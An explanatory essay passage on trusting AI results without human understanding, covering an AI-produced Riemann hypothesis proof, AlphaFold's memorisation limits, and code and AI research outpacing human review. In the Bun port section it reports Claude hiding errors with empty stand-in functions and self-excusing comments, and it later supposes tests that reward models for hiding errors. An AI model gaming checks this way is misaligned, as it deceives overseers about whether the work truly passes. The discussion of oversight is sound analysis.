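Most mathematicians who are reluctant to celebrate the proof don't doubt that it is correct. James Maynard, a Fields medallist at Oxford, said he was "super excited" but found it "slightly unsatisfying" that the proof came from AI, and noted that nobody fully understands it yet. Conrad criticised Alpöge for releasing the proof before fully understanding it.

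Their argument is unusually strong for this theorem because most mathematicians already believed it, so learning that it is true changed few minds. In a March interview that Understanding AI quotes, Tao said people value such problems partly because a solution seems to require new mathematics or a new connection between distant areas. On that view, a bare certificate lacks the ideas mathematicians wanted.

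But verification is valuable even without understanding. Hundreds of papers and books explore what would follow if the hypothesis were true, and their conclusions can now become theorems. In 1853 Pafnuty Chebyshev claimed that primes that leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4 outweigh those that leave 1, if larger primes count for less in a particular way. Of the 24 odd primes below 100, 13 leave 3 and 11 leave 1. Neroli (2026) notes in *On the Fujii conjectures* that Hardy, Littlewood and Landau proved this claim equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis for one Dirichlet L-function. Alpöge's proof covers that function, so it also proves Chebyshev's claim. Neroli uses the same case of the hypothesis to disprove one conjecture from 1988 and prove another.

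Other researchers have started to cite the code directly. *Sharp tails for arguments of Dirichlet L-functions* (2026), a paper from the same month, cites the exact version of Alpöge's code, names the formal theorems in it and lists Sutherland's verification files. Timothy Nguyen defends this practice, and refusing it would mean ignoring a theorem that is better checked than most in journals.

The risk is that people who can use a theorem will lose interest in explaining it. That didn't happen in the first two weeks after Alpöge's release, when several groups competed to produce shorter accounts. But the Riemann hypothesis was the most famous open problem in mathematics, and an obscure lemma with the same certificate might go unexplained for decades.

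It is therefore reasonable to cite the Riemann hypothesis as a theorem now, but to wait before claiming that mathematicians understand why it is true. With a traditional proof, mathematicians earned credit for establishing a result and for understanding it at the same time. Alpöge and Claude have earned the first kind of credit, but much of the second is still available to whoever can explain the difficult parts to other specialists.

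### What the Clay Institute requires

The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a Millennium Prize for the Riemann hypothesis, as it does for the Navier–Stokes problem. According to Business Standard, the institute requires publication in a qualifying outlet, at least two years of scrutiny and general acceptance by mathematicians. No journal had published a complete account by early December 2026, so under these rules the institute could not award the prize before December 2028.

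Martin Bridson, the institute's president, called the proof "an announcement of historic significance" and said that understanding it would take time. The institute has not decided whether Alpöge can receive the prize. According to IBTimes Australia, Bridson told BBC News that "the rules of the prize were drawn up in a pre-AI era."

The institute has been flexible about who does the explaining. Grigori Perelman posted his proof of the Poincaré conjecture online in 2002 and 2003, in about 70 dense pages, and never submitted it to a journal. Other mathematicians spent several years writing much longer accounts, and the institute awarded him the prize in 2010. But Perelman understood his own proof and had explained it in lectures. In Alpöge's case, the institute will have to decide whether "general acceptance" means that mathematicians agree the theorem is true, or that enough of them can explain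 the proof.

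## Using predicted protein structures without an explanation

Biologists who predict protein structures with AI rely on experiments to confirm them, because no program can confirm a molecule's shape the way a proof assistant can confirm a proof that nobody understands. A protein is a chain of amino acids whose folded shape largely determines what it does. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts that shape from the order of the amino acids. Google DeepMind and EMBL-EBI's *AlphaFold Protein Structure Database* offers more than 260 million predictions.

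Biologists can use a predicted structure to find a pocket where a drug might bind and plan an experiment. But nobody can state the rule that leads from the amino acids to the shape. AlphaFold2, released in 2021, encodes this rule in 93 million learned numbers, according to *Neural spectroscopy of AlphaFold2 reveals encoded protein conformational landscapes* (2026). AlphaFold therefore only partly meets the learnability requirement, because people can learn from each structure without learning how to work out the next one.

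### How researchers check a prediction

The fairest test uses structures that the model can't have seen. In a recurring competition called CASP, entrants predict structures that laboratories have measured but not yet published. Other researchers use structures published after a model's training data ends. They compare the predicted and measured positions of n atoms with the root-mean-square deviation, where dᵢ is the distance by which atom i is misplaced:

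RMSD = √((d₁² + d₂² + … + dₙ²) / n)

RMSD is measured in ångströms (Å), each a ten-billionth of a metre. A prediction for a ligand (a small molecule, such as a drug, that binds to a protein) usually passes if its RMSD is below 2 Å. A four-atom ligand with errors of 1, 1, 1 and 3 Å has an RMSD of 1.7 Å, so it passes despite one badly placed atom. Another score, LDDT, measures how well a prediction reproduces the distances between neighbouring atoms.

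AlphaFold also estimates the LDDT score that each part of its prediction would get. This estimate, called pLDDT, runs from 0 to 100 and serves as a confidence score. According to *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics* (Masters, Mahmoud and Lill, 2025), a score above 70 indicates that the protein's backbone is probably right, though its side chains may be misplaced. A score above 90 indicates that the structure is very likely to agree closely with experiment.

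pLDDT is the model's estimate of its own accuracy, and a score of 90 doesn't mean that the structure has a 90% chance of being right. The model learned to make this estimate from known structures, so the estimate can fail on unfamiliar proteins, just as the prediction can. A protein with a high score can still have a second shape.

### Accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar cases

The Scientist's *AlphaFold Can Now Predict Protein Complex Structures at Scale* puts AlphaFold2's accuracy at almost 90%, compared with at most 60% for earlier systems. Newer "co-folding" models, such as AlphaFold3, predict the structure of a protein together with whatever binds to it. On the PoseBusters benchmark, AlphaFold3 placed 80.5% of ligands within 2 Å, or 93.2% when given the binding pocket (*On the generalization and usability of cofolding models for GPCR drug discovery*). AutoDock Vina, a docking program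 based on physical forces, places about 60% when given the pocket.

These averages conceal a steep decline. Škrinjar, Eberhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods*, tested four co-folding models on 2,600 structures published after their training data ended in September 2021. They scored each structure's resemblance to its closest training example:

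similarity = share of the binding pocket in common × overlap between the ligands' poses

A structure that shares 80% of the pocket and half of the pose gets a similarity score of 40 out of 100. All four models did worse as similarity fell, whatever their confidence scores. They usually found the right pocket but placed unfamiliar ligands wrongly inside it. Boltz-2, a later model, was trained on more than 25,000 additional database entries, which made more cases familiar but did not improve its results on unfamiliar ones.

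Older methods can still outperform co-folding models on complexes unlike those in the training data. *Molecular docking versus co-folding for protein–peptide pose prediction* tested both approaches on such complexes, each made of a protein and a short amino-acid chain. The top-ranked prediction from the docking program HADDOCK was of high quality in 73.7% of cases, well ahead of every co-folding model. But HADDOCK's task was easier in one respect, because it didn't have to predict how binding changes a protein's shape.

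Some evidence is more favourable to the AI models. *Large-scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across hundreds of Mac1–ligand complexes* reports that searches for new ligands using AlphaFold2's structures found about as many, and of similar quality, as searches using measured structures. AlphaFold2's structures had done worse than measured ones in tests on known ligands, so such tests may understate how useful a predicted structure is. Isomorphic Labs, DeepMind's sister company for drug discovery, claims in its own report that its new system doubles AlphaFold3's accuracy on unfamiliar structures, according to The Decoder's *Google's AI drug discovery spinoff Isomorphic Labs claims major leap*.

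### Proteins that switch between two folds

Perhaps 4–5% of proteins can switch from one fold to a quite different one. They are a good test of what AlphaFold has learned, because a model that had learned the general rules of folding should predict both folds, while one that relied on memorized structures might predict only those in its training data.

In *AlphaFold predictions of fold-switched conformations are driven by structure memorization*, Chakravarty, Schafer and colleagues (2024) generated more than 280,000 structures with several versions of AlphaFold. They found a 35% success rate for proteins whose second fold was probably in the training data. In *Fold-switching proteins push the boundaries of conformational ensemble prediction*, Lee and Porter (2026) report that there were 92 of these proteins, and that AlphaFold succeeded with only one of seven whose second fold it had not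 seen. Seven is too few to show much, because even if the true success rate for these were also 35%, there would be about a 23% chance of one success or none.

Schafer and Porter (2025), in *AlphaFold2's training set powers its predictions of some fold‐switched conformations*, used a more direct test. CFold has the same design as AlphaFold2, but its makers trained it without the second folds of many proteins. Schafer and Porter chose eight fold-switching proteins, seven of which had a second fold that was not in CFold's training data. AlphaFold2 predicts both folds for seven of the eight. CFold predicted only one of the seven missing folds accurately and with high confidence, although the researchers generated between 1,300 and 4,300 structures per protein.

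CFold's confidence scores didn't reliably separate correct structures from incorrect ones. For the one protein with both folds in its training data, it gave an incorrect structure a score of 82 and a correct one a score of 70.

Memorisation is the simplest explanation for the difference between the two models. CFold's smaller training set may also have prevented it from learning broader principles. But earlier work found that AlphaFold2's design does nearly as well with 10,000 training structures as with 100,000, and CFold had more than 50,000. CFold can also generalise beyond its training data. Bryant and Noé, who built it, found that it predicted 57% of alternative shapes that were not in that data, mostly where the change was small or moderate.

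Lee and Porter give an example of this failure. AlphaFold2 and AlphaFold3 both predict that pro-interleukin-18, the precursor of a human immune protein, has the same shape as the finished protein, whose structure is in the training data. Experiments show that the precursor's shape is substantially different.

### Whether drug-binding models have learned the physics

Masters and colleagues tested four co-folding models by disrupting the site where the protein CDK2 binds the molecule ATP. Positively charged amino acids in CDK2 help hold ATP, which is negatively charged. The researchers replaced the eleven amino acids around ATP in three different ways and used each model to predict the new structures. They also simulated the physical forces to estimate how often ATP would stay in place.

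| Replacement | ATP bound in the simulation | What the four models predicted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 61% | ATP in its normal place |
| Glycine, which has almost no side chain | 42% | Nearly the same pose |
| Phenylalanine, which is bulky and repels water | 0% | ATP in or near the old pocket, sometimes overlapping the protein |
| Amino acids with opposite properties | 0% | ATP still in the old pocket |

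The last two rows are strong evidence against the models. The glycine row is weaker evidence, because ATP might really stay there much of the time. The reference is also a simulation, and nobody measured the altered proteins.

The pattern extends beyond CDK2. Masters and colleagues made the same changes to 285 protein–ligand complexes and used AlphaFold3 to predict the resulting structures. Among its high-confidence predictions, 78% had the ligand in the measured position before the changes, and between 42% and 52% still did afterwards. The damage therefore changed many predictions, but AlphaFold3 kept between half and two thirds of the poses it had originally got right.

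They suggest that the input is part of the cause. Most of these models look up related proteins before predicting a structure. Changing eleven amino acids probably leaves the list of related proteins the same, so the model receives much of the same information as before.

*What Do Co-Folding Models Learn?* (Hasyim, 2026) finds that these models combine physics with memorised training data. Hasyim developed a way to sample the shapes that Boltz-2 can produce, including rare ones. The model showed physically reasonable changes of shape, but it favoured shapes close to the crystal structures in its training data.

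### The argument from drugs of unknown mechanism

Some bioethicists argue that medicine shouldn't require explanations from tools like these. For nearly a century, doctors prescribed aspirin for pain without knowing how it worked. A clinical trial randomly assigns patients to a treatment or a comparison, so it can show that the treatment helps even if nobody knows why.

Plausible explanations have also misled doctors. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy for breast cancer because they believed removing more tissue would make the cancer less likely to return. Trials eventually showed they were wrong. On this view, choosing a less accurate tool because people can explain it harms patients, and regulators should instead restrict each tool to the tasks where tests have shown it works.

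*On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, a review of this debate, finds a compelling case against unexplained systems that act autonomously, but not against all unexplained medical AI. Protein prediction is relatively easy to defend because a drug designed from a predicted structure still has to go through its own trials, so a wrong structure is more likely to waste a laboratory's money than to hurt a patient. If biologists had waited for a theory of folding, they would have gone without millions of useful predictions.

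### What a successful test can't promise

One objection to relying on tests is that they show how accurate predictions are only under conditions like those tested. Rich Caruana and colleagues described a neural network that predicted deaths from pneumonia more accurately than other methods and rated patients with asthma as low-risk. Their risk was low because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care. A hospital that used the prediction to send them home would have withheld the treatment that made the prediction accurate.

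Averages can mislead in the same way. Suppose a model places 90% of familiar ligands correctly but only 30% of unfamiliar ones. It would score 84% on a benchmark where 90% of the ligands are familiar, but only 42% in a drug project where 20% are.

An explanation can help people anticipate such cases. Anyone who knows that like charges repel can expect problems if chemists replace ATP's negative groups with positive ones. When Masters and colleagues made that change, two of the four models still placed the molecule in almost the same position.

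Explanations can be wrong too, as the surgeons' theory was, and users can learn a tool's limits without knowing how it works. A chemist can use Škrinjar and colleagues' similarity score to judge when to distrust a prediction, much as a doctor can check a drug label to see which patients a medicine is approved for. But someone has to find the right measure first. Škrinjar and colleagues showed that the usual checks for overlap with training data missed many close matches. Masters and colleagues looked for a property that would separate the complexes where AlphaFold3 ignored the damage from those where it didn't, but neither the protein's family nor the ligand's weight or polarity clearly separated them.

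A predicted structure is a reasonable starting point when it resembles structures the model has predicted well. For a new kind of drug or a protein that may switch folds, a laboratory should check the structure by experiment or physical simulation before relying on it.

### How testing differs from proof

A Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis would cover every zero the theorem mentions, including those nobody will ever calculate, whereas a test of predicted protein structures covers only the proteins someone has measured. What the test suggests about the rest depends on how people chose the sample. If biologists measured 3,000 randomly chosen proteins from the AlphaFold database and every prediction was right, they could be 95% confident that no more than about 0.1% of the database was wrong. That could still leave about 260,000 wrong structures, and the test would not show which ones they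 were.

Laboratories have not measured a random sample of proteins, because some are hard to purify or crystallise and others have no fixed shape. A high score on measured proteins is weaker evidence of accuracy on these kinds.

Biologists can't close this gap by asking for a proof. A proof starts from axioms, and no set of axioms specifies the shape a protein takes in a cell. Even a perfect derivation from the laws of physics would depend on a simplified description of the cell, which someone would have to test.

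### What researchers have extracted from the models

Researchers have started to look inside these models for principles that people could learn. *Two Stages of Folding* (Lu, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2026) studied ESMFold, OpenFold and Boltz-1. The researchers took the internal numbers that a model computes for a hairpin, where the protein chain doubles back on itself, and copied them into its calculation for a protein that normally forms coils called helices. In about 40% of some 10,000 attempts, the model then predicted a hairpin. The timing of these effects within the calculation showed that all three models first combine chemical information about pairs of amino acids, such as their charges, and later work out the distances between them.

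To find out whether the models use charge, Lu and colleagues subtracted the average internal numbers for negatively charged amino acids from those for positively charged ones. This gave a direction v. They then changed the numbers s for two neighbouring helices:

first helix: s + αv; second helix: s − αv

α sets the strength of the change. Making the helices appear oppositely charged caused all three models to predict hairpins. In ESMFold, giving the two strands of a real hairpin the same charge pushed them about 10 Å further apart. The models have therefore learned something about attraction and repulsion, though they didn't always apply it in the drug-binding tests.

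But structural biologists already knew that opposite charges help hold hairpins together. Other studies have mostly recovered familiar ideas too. In *PairSAE*, Migliorini, Rontogiannis and colleagues (2026) found features inside Boltz-2 that match existing descriptions of proteins. *Structure, Not Sequence* (2026) describes ESMFold's calculation as a network of named concepts and reports that known biochemistry supports about 73% of the links. The rest might include discoveries, but they might also be errors by ESMFold or the language model that helped name the concepts.

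These methods are better at recognising known ideas than at finding new ones, because researchers judge a feature by whether it matches something they can already name. The work on AlphaZero went further by filtering out familiar concepts and testing the rest on grandmasters. For proteins, *Match and Correct*, a November 2026 study of OpenFold, says it is still unknown which principles determine a protein's structure and how the network applies them.

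## Software and AI research produced faster than people can review

Programmers can run a program as often as they like, whereas laboratories have to measure proteins one at a time, so software is a favourable case for relying on tests instead of understanding. Developers have also long reviewed each other's changes before they take effect, and they keep records of who reviewed each change. These records show what happens to human review when AI increases output.

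Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all report that AI writes at least 75% of their new code, according to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026). Amplifying's *Coding Agents Index* (2026) cites a stock-market filing in which Anthropic puts its figure for September at over 90%.

### A company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) follows a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer told engineers in June 2025 to use AI to double, within a year, the number of pull requests they merged each month. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which a colleague normally reviews before the author merges it into the shared code. The company did not limit the use of AI tools, so its results are probably better than most companies could expect.

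The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer wrote 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, so the company reached its target in the tenth month. The median pull request also grew from 35 lines to 61, so developers didn't reach the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces.

To estimate how much of the increase came from AI, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after that person started using it:

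log(yᵢₜ) = αᵢ + β·Aᵢₜ + γ·log(1 + Cᵢ,ₜ₋₁) + θ·Pₜ + εᵢₜ

Here y is the number of pull requests that developer i wrote in month t, and α is that developer's usual level. A is 1 in months when the developer used AI, C counts the lines AI had written for them up to the month before, P is 1 after the announcement, and ε is the unexplained remainder. At April 2026 levels of use, starting to use AI contributes 0.14, accumulated use 0.45 and the announcement −0.05. These add up to 0.54, and e^0.54 is about 1.72, which means about 72% more pull requests.

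A stricter version that removes anything affecting all developers in the same month gives 46%. That figure is still uncertain because developers chose when to start, and productive developers naturally accumulate more AI-written code.

The company's number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold while its number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so the load on each reviewer roughly doubled.

| Share of pull requests | Earlier | By April 2026 |
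| --- | --- | --- |
| At least one person reviewed it | 89% | 68% |
| A person wrote a comment on it | 39% | 21% |
| People approved it without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| An AI tool reviewed it | 19% | 84% |

If the earlier percentages describe the same months as the earlier volume, the number of pull requests with a human comment grew by a factor of about 1.7 (3.1 × 21/39), and the number that nobody reviewed grew by a factor of about nine (3.1 × 32/11). People therefore reviewed more pull requests than before, but the total grew faster, so the share they reviewed fell.

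The median reviewer's approvals without comments roughly doubled, while their reviews with comments stayed at about three a month. This suggests that reviewers had run out of time to comment. An approval without comments doesn't prove that nobody read the change, though, since a careful reviewer may have nothing to add.

Careful review also stayed slow. Before the surge, nine in ten changes that received a written human comment were finished within about 63 hours, compared with about 73 hours in 2026. The company's overall waiting times fell, but mainly because more changes skipped this kind of review.

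### What a flat revert rate can show

In a study by He and colleagues, the share of pull requests that reverse an earlier change fell slightly. One might expect it to rise if weaker review had let many more bad changes through. After merging an AI-written change, developers opened more bug fixes than after other changes, but they also opened more new features, by almost the same margin. The share of pull requests that developers merged declined only a little, from 91% to 85%.

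This is good evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. It is much weaker evidence that quality stayed the same, because developers undo a change only after someone notices a problem. As a simplification:

revert rate = share of changes with a serious defect × chance that someone notices it

Suppose 4% of changes have a serious defect, and people notice and revert half of these. The revert rate is then 2%, and another 2% of changes contain a defect that nobody has found. If the share with defects doubles to 8% and people notice only a quarter of them, the revert rate is still 2%, but 6% of changes contain a hidden defect. Defects could easily become both more common and less often noticed in a company where people read less of the code.

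He and colleagues acknowledge that reverts miss many defects, service failures and code that will be hard to maintain. They also cite *Investigating Autonomous Agent Contributions in the Wild* (Popescu, Gros and colleagues, 2026) as evidence that developers rewrite agent-written code more than other code.

Bodkin and colleagues found a similar pattern in public code from 224 organisations that work on AI. Between early 2024 and mid-2026, reviewers' comments per thousand lines of code fell to 46% of the earlier rate for changes with no sign of AI use, and to 36% for changes with signs of it. The typical regular contributor submitted nearly three times as much code, so reviewers may have written as many comments as before, but across more code. Outside a small group of accounts that submit changes in bulk, most changes still got some human review.

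### One engineer and a million lines

Bun is a widely used program for running and packaging JavaScript code. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wrote it in Zig, a programming language in which programmers have to release memory by hand, and mistakes in doing so caused crashes and memory leaks. The language Rust prevents many of these mistakes automatically. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) estimates that three engineers would have needed about a year to translate Bun's 535,496 lines. He did it in 11 days with Claude in May 2026. Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and makes Claude.

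Sumner first spent about three hours working out with Claude how to translate each pattern in the old code, and Claude wrote up the results as a guide. Claude then wrote a second document on how long each piece of data must stay in memory. After a trial on three files, up to 64 copies of Claude working at once translated all 1,448 files. For each piece of work, one copy wrote the code and two others reviewed it. The reviewers saw only the change, not the writer's reasoning, and were told to assume the change was wrong.

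The first complete version didn't compile, and fixing its tangled structure exposed about 16,000 errors. At one point Claude hid errors by replacing the functions that caused them with empty stand-ins. It had also started writing long comments to excuse its workarounds. Sumner instructed the reviewers to reject such code, and reports that both problems stopped within hours. Once the program ran, Claude repaired it until it passed Bun's existing test suite, which makes nearly 1.4 million individual checks on Linux. Sumner confirmed that the tests were really running, tried some commands himself and merged the result, which added just over a million lines.

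Sumner can't have read all the code Claude wrote. At 400 lines an hour, 12 hours a day, he would have covered about 5% of it in the 11 days. At its fastest, Claude wrote more in one minute than he could read in three hours at that speed. He says he read the guide and the document on memory, monitored the output, compared many passages of the old and new code side by side, and checked that Claude's reviewers were catching real mistakes.

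So he understood the method and the design, and relied on tests for most of the details. He argues, fairly as far as the design goes, that anyone who understands the Zig code will understand the Rust code, because the translation kept its structure. But people built up that understanding and the tests over five years of work on Bun, and a new program of the same size would have neither.

The port introduced 19 known errors, which the team has since fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. In one case, the old code added a file to a list inside a check that always runs. The equivalent check in Rust runs only in test versions, so the released program never added the file. Comparing the two versions side by side is a poor way to catch such errors because the code looks alike, and the test suite missed them too.

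The results are still impressive. By Sumner's count, the new version fixes 128 old bugs. In one test, its memory use levelled off at about 600 MB, while the old version's reached 6.7 GB. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, has run on the new version since June, and *Bun 1.4* (jarred, ciro and colleagues, 2026) announced its general release on 20 August. Sumner says the team would never have attempted the port without AI, so requiring someone to read every line might have left users with the old bugs indefinitely.

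### Why more code leads to few extra releases

Across the industry, much of the extra code written with AI has not reached users. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) covers more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. Tools that complete a line of code raised coding activity by 40%. The cumulative gain rose to 140% with agents that work alongside a developer, and to 180% with agents that work on their own. But according to MIT Sloan's September account of the research, developers started only 50% more projects and made only 30% more releases.

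Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap to steps that still depend on people. They estimate the elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort, which measures how easily one can replace the other, at 0.25. In a standard formula for combining AI work A with human work H, giving each equal weight, output is:

Y = (½·A^ρ + ½·H^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/0.25 = −3

If AI work (A) rises from 1 to 2.8, a gain of 180%, and human effort (H) stays at 1, output rises by only 24%. Even unlimited AI work would raise output by no more than 26%. The equal weights are assumed for illustration, but the formula shows how fixed human effort can limit the gain from any amount of AI-written code.

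Much of the extra code may not have been worth releasing. Across four app marketplaces, the number of new apps rose moderately but total use did not rise, which fits this explanation better than the idea that a bottleneck is delaying useful software.

### AI research that AI leads

A company that sells software has to release it before customers benefit, but an AI company can use a new model internally to help build the next one long before any release. Steps done by people may therefore slow AI research less than they slow commercial software, unless the AI company requires them.

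In September 2026, Anthropic published a measure of how much of its AI research Claude does. Claude "leads" a task if it completes most of it from a high-level request while a person supervises, redirects it and approves the output. Claude led under 1% of the work in February and 26% in August. It was at least a collaborator in over 90% of the work. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings, so they need outside confirmation.

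Bodkin and colleagues point out that a person can do everything in this definition without understanding the work. A supervisor could look at a final score, ask for another attempt and approve the next result. They also cite a post by Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, describing Anthropic's development process as largely automated, with automatic reviews and people stepping in only for exceptions. Cherny says Anthropic is moving towards the next stage, in which hundreds or thousands of agents would run at once and Claude would start most of them.

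Staff at Anthropic and OpenAI have described losing track of their work. An Anthropic employee wrote that on days when everything breaks, "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore." Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, said, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". These individual remarks don't show how common the experience is.

OpenAI publishes figures on how often people have to intervene in an agent's work. Someone can intervene just because a test failed, so an intervention doesn't necessarily show that the person understands what the agent is doing.

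Independent evidence suggests that expert judgement still matters. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 unpublished research questions from papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both resulting papers. A further run on one question, using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, gave similar results. Two cases are too few to show how often agents fail. However, the original authors were unusually qualified to judge the papers because they had worked on the same questions, and most AI-led research won't have such a reviewer.

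### Why no proof checker can settle most of these questions

Compilers, which turn source code into programs a computer can run, already do for software a little of what Lean does for mathematics. In ordinary Rust code, the compiler rejects any program that uses memory after releasing it, even if no person has read the code. About 4% of Bun's Rust code is in sections where the compiler doesn't enforce all of its memory-safety rules, often because the code calls older C or C++ libraries.

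This guarantee covers only one kind of mistake. A compiler can't check whether a program does what its users want, because nobody has written that down precisely. Fermat's Last Theorem was stated precisely centuries before anyone proved it, but developers often discover what a program should do while writing it.

*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* notes that proof establishes mathematical claims, while empirical sciences depend on experiment. This makes AI research harder to review. If a researcher claimed that a new training method makes a model more honest, Lean could check the arithmetic, but not whether the test measures honesty or whether the result will hold for the next model. People have to judge both, with the same uncertainty about untested cases as in protein prediction.

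An undetected mistake can also do lasting damage. Suppose a faulty test gives a high score to models that hide their errors. Researchers who train a model to do well on this test will make it better at hiding errors. If they use the model to write tests for its successor, the new tests may share the fault. A software company can undo a bad change in minutes, but Bodkin and colleagues note that removing a flaw from a trained model may require retraining it, and that the flaw may be undetectable in the finished model.

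Even reviewers who rarely miss a flaw will probably let some through when there is enough work to review. If building a model involves 1,000 separate contributions and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of carrying an undetected flaw, the chance of at least one such flaw is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. Over three generations of models, it rises to about 95%. Many flaws would be harmless and later work would remove others, so these figures are not estimates of how often models go badly wrong.

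### How review becomes a formality

Review can become a formality without anyone deciding to abandon it. Output grows faster than the number of reviewers, and reviewers save time by approving changes without comment. Managers see that nothing has broken, so they let automated tools approve routine changes. People then read less of the code, know less about it and find the next change harder to judge. Eventually, a reviewer may have to ask an AI system what a change does before approving it.

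The company that He and colleagues studied was partway to producing software faster than people could review it. It measured success by the number of merged pull requests, which rose throughout the period studied but didn't show who had read them.

Using AI can also weaken the skills that review requires. Bodkin and colleagues cite randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin in which developers learned to use an unfamiliar code library. Those who had AI help were worse at understanding the concepts, reading code and finding errors, and on average they weren't significantly faster. Developers who learn this way may later review AI-written code poorly.

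Falling rates of written comments and faster approvals of longer changes are warning signs that people aren't keeping up with review. Neither is conclusive, because a team might discuss changes in person or its code might have improved. More comments wouldn't prove that people are keeping up, since an AI system can write them.

A company could test for a pretext more directly by planting errors in a sample of changes and counting how many its reviewers catch, or by asking whoever approved a change to explain it without AI help. Reviewers can fail both tests even if they approved the changes in good faith.

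People could probably understand most of this code. Bodkin and colleagues expect the volume of AI output to overwhelm human oversight long before AI systems produce work that experts can't follow. The immediate danger is therefore that companies will deal with the backlog by approving work without properly reviewing it.

### The case for and against slowing AI development

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wrote that AI was advancing drastically faster, mainly because AI systems were increasingly able to build their successors. He proposed placing independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating internationally. Anthropic committed to bringing in the evaluators, and OpenAI promised to do the same.

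The main argument for pacing is that safeguards take time to develop, and AI-led research leaves less time to develop them. Rules that apply only when a company releases a model may take effect too late, because companies use new models in their own research first. Bodkin and colleagues point to recent serious incidents with models that were not yet public. They also cite a survey in which 14 of 25 AI researchers ranked automated AI research as a serious or primary risk.

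Pacing has drawbacks. A company that slows down alone may lose its lead to one that takes less care, and Bodkin and colleagues recognise that such competition could also weaken any safety checks that companies adopt. Delay would also hold back useful work, such as the repairs to Bun. Exactly when companies should slow down is hard to define, and one researcher in the survey warned that the more concrete a limit becomes, the less it has to do with the danger people are worried about.

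Some developers disagree that people need to inspect the work. Bodkin and colleagues describe two efforts to automate AI research fully, a research agenda by Lu and colleagues and a start-up called Recursive. Both groups acknowledge that doing so safely is an unsolved problem. If automated review becomes more reliable than human review, there will be less reason to wait for people. In the Bun port, AI reviewers caught serious errors but also let some errors through.

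According to Bodkin and colleagues, Amodei's essay ties the pace of development to capability checkpoints, which depend on what a model can do. It doesn't tie the pace to human understanding. Bodkin and colleagues also examine a proposal by Lifland and colleagues to cap the computing power companies use to make models more capable, and to require a delay before a company may use a new model for AI research. A delay gives people time to understand a model, but a company could let that time pass without anyone studying the model.

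### A rule that would stop work nobody can explain

Bodkin and colleagues propose making human understanding a condition for continuing research. Independent auditors would choose a piece of research, such as a change to how a company trains its models, and question the people responsible at short notice. The meeting would last perhaps 90 minutes, and staff could use AI to find and display their work but not to answer questions. Each important aspect would need an adequate explanation from at least one person, but no individual would have to know everything.

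If the team failed, the company would have to pause any release that depended on the work, including releases for internal use, until the team could explain it. A department that failed repeatedly would lose its authority to release anything. The scheme resembles Tao's proposed rule for mathematicians, but would apply to company work that is never published in a journal.

The auditors would need to examine only a sample. If a share f of all projects would fail, the chance of finding at least one failure in n randomly chosen audits is:

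1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If a quarter of projects would fail an audit, 17 audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If only 5% would fail, 17 audits have a 58% chance, and reaching 99% would take 90. The scheme is therefore better at detecting a widespread loss of understanding than at finding the one misunderstood change that does the most harm.

To pass an audit, staff would have to explain the design, the code, the process and the results, but not why the trained model behaves as it does, since researchers in the field don't know. A team could therefore pass every audit and still produce a model whose workings nobody understands.

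Independent auditors with the necessary expertise are scarce, and many depend on AI companies for access or income. Bodkin and colleagues have not yet tested the scheme. They propose starting with a trial at a leading AI company, which would have to review and respond to the auditors' findings but would not have to stop work because of them.
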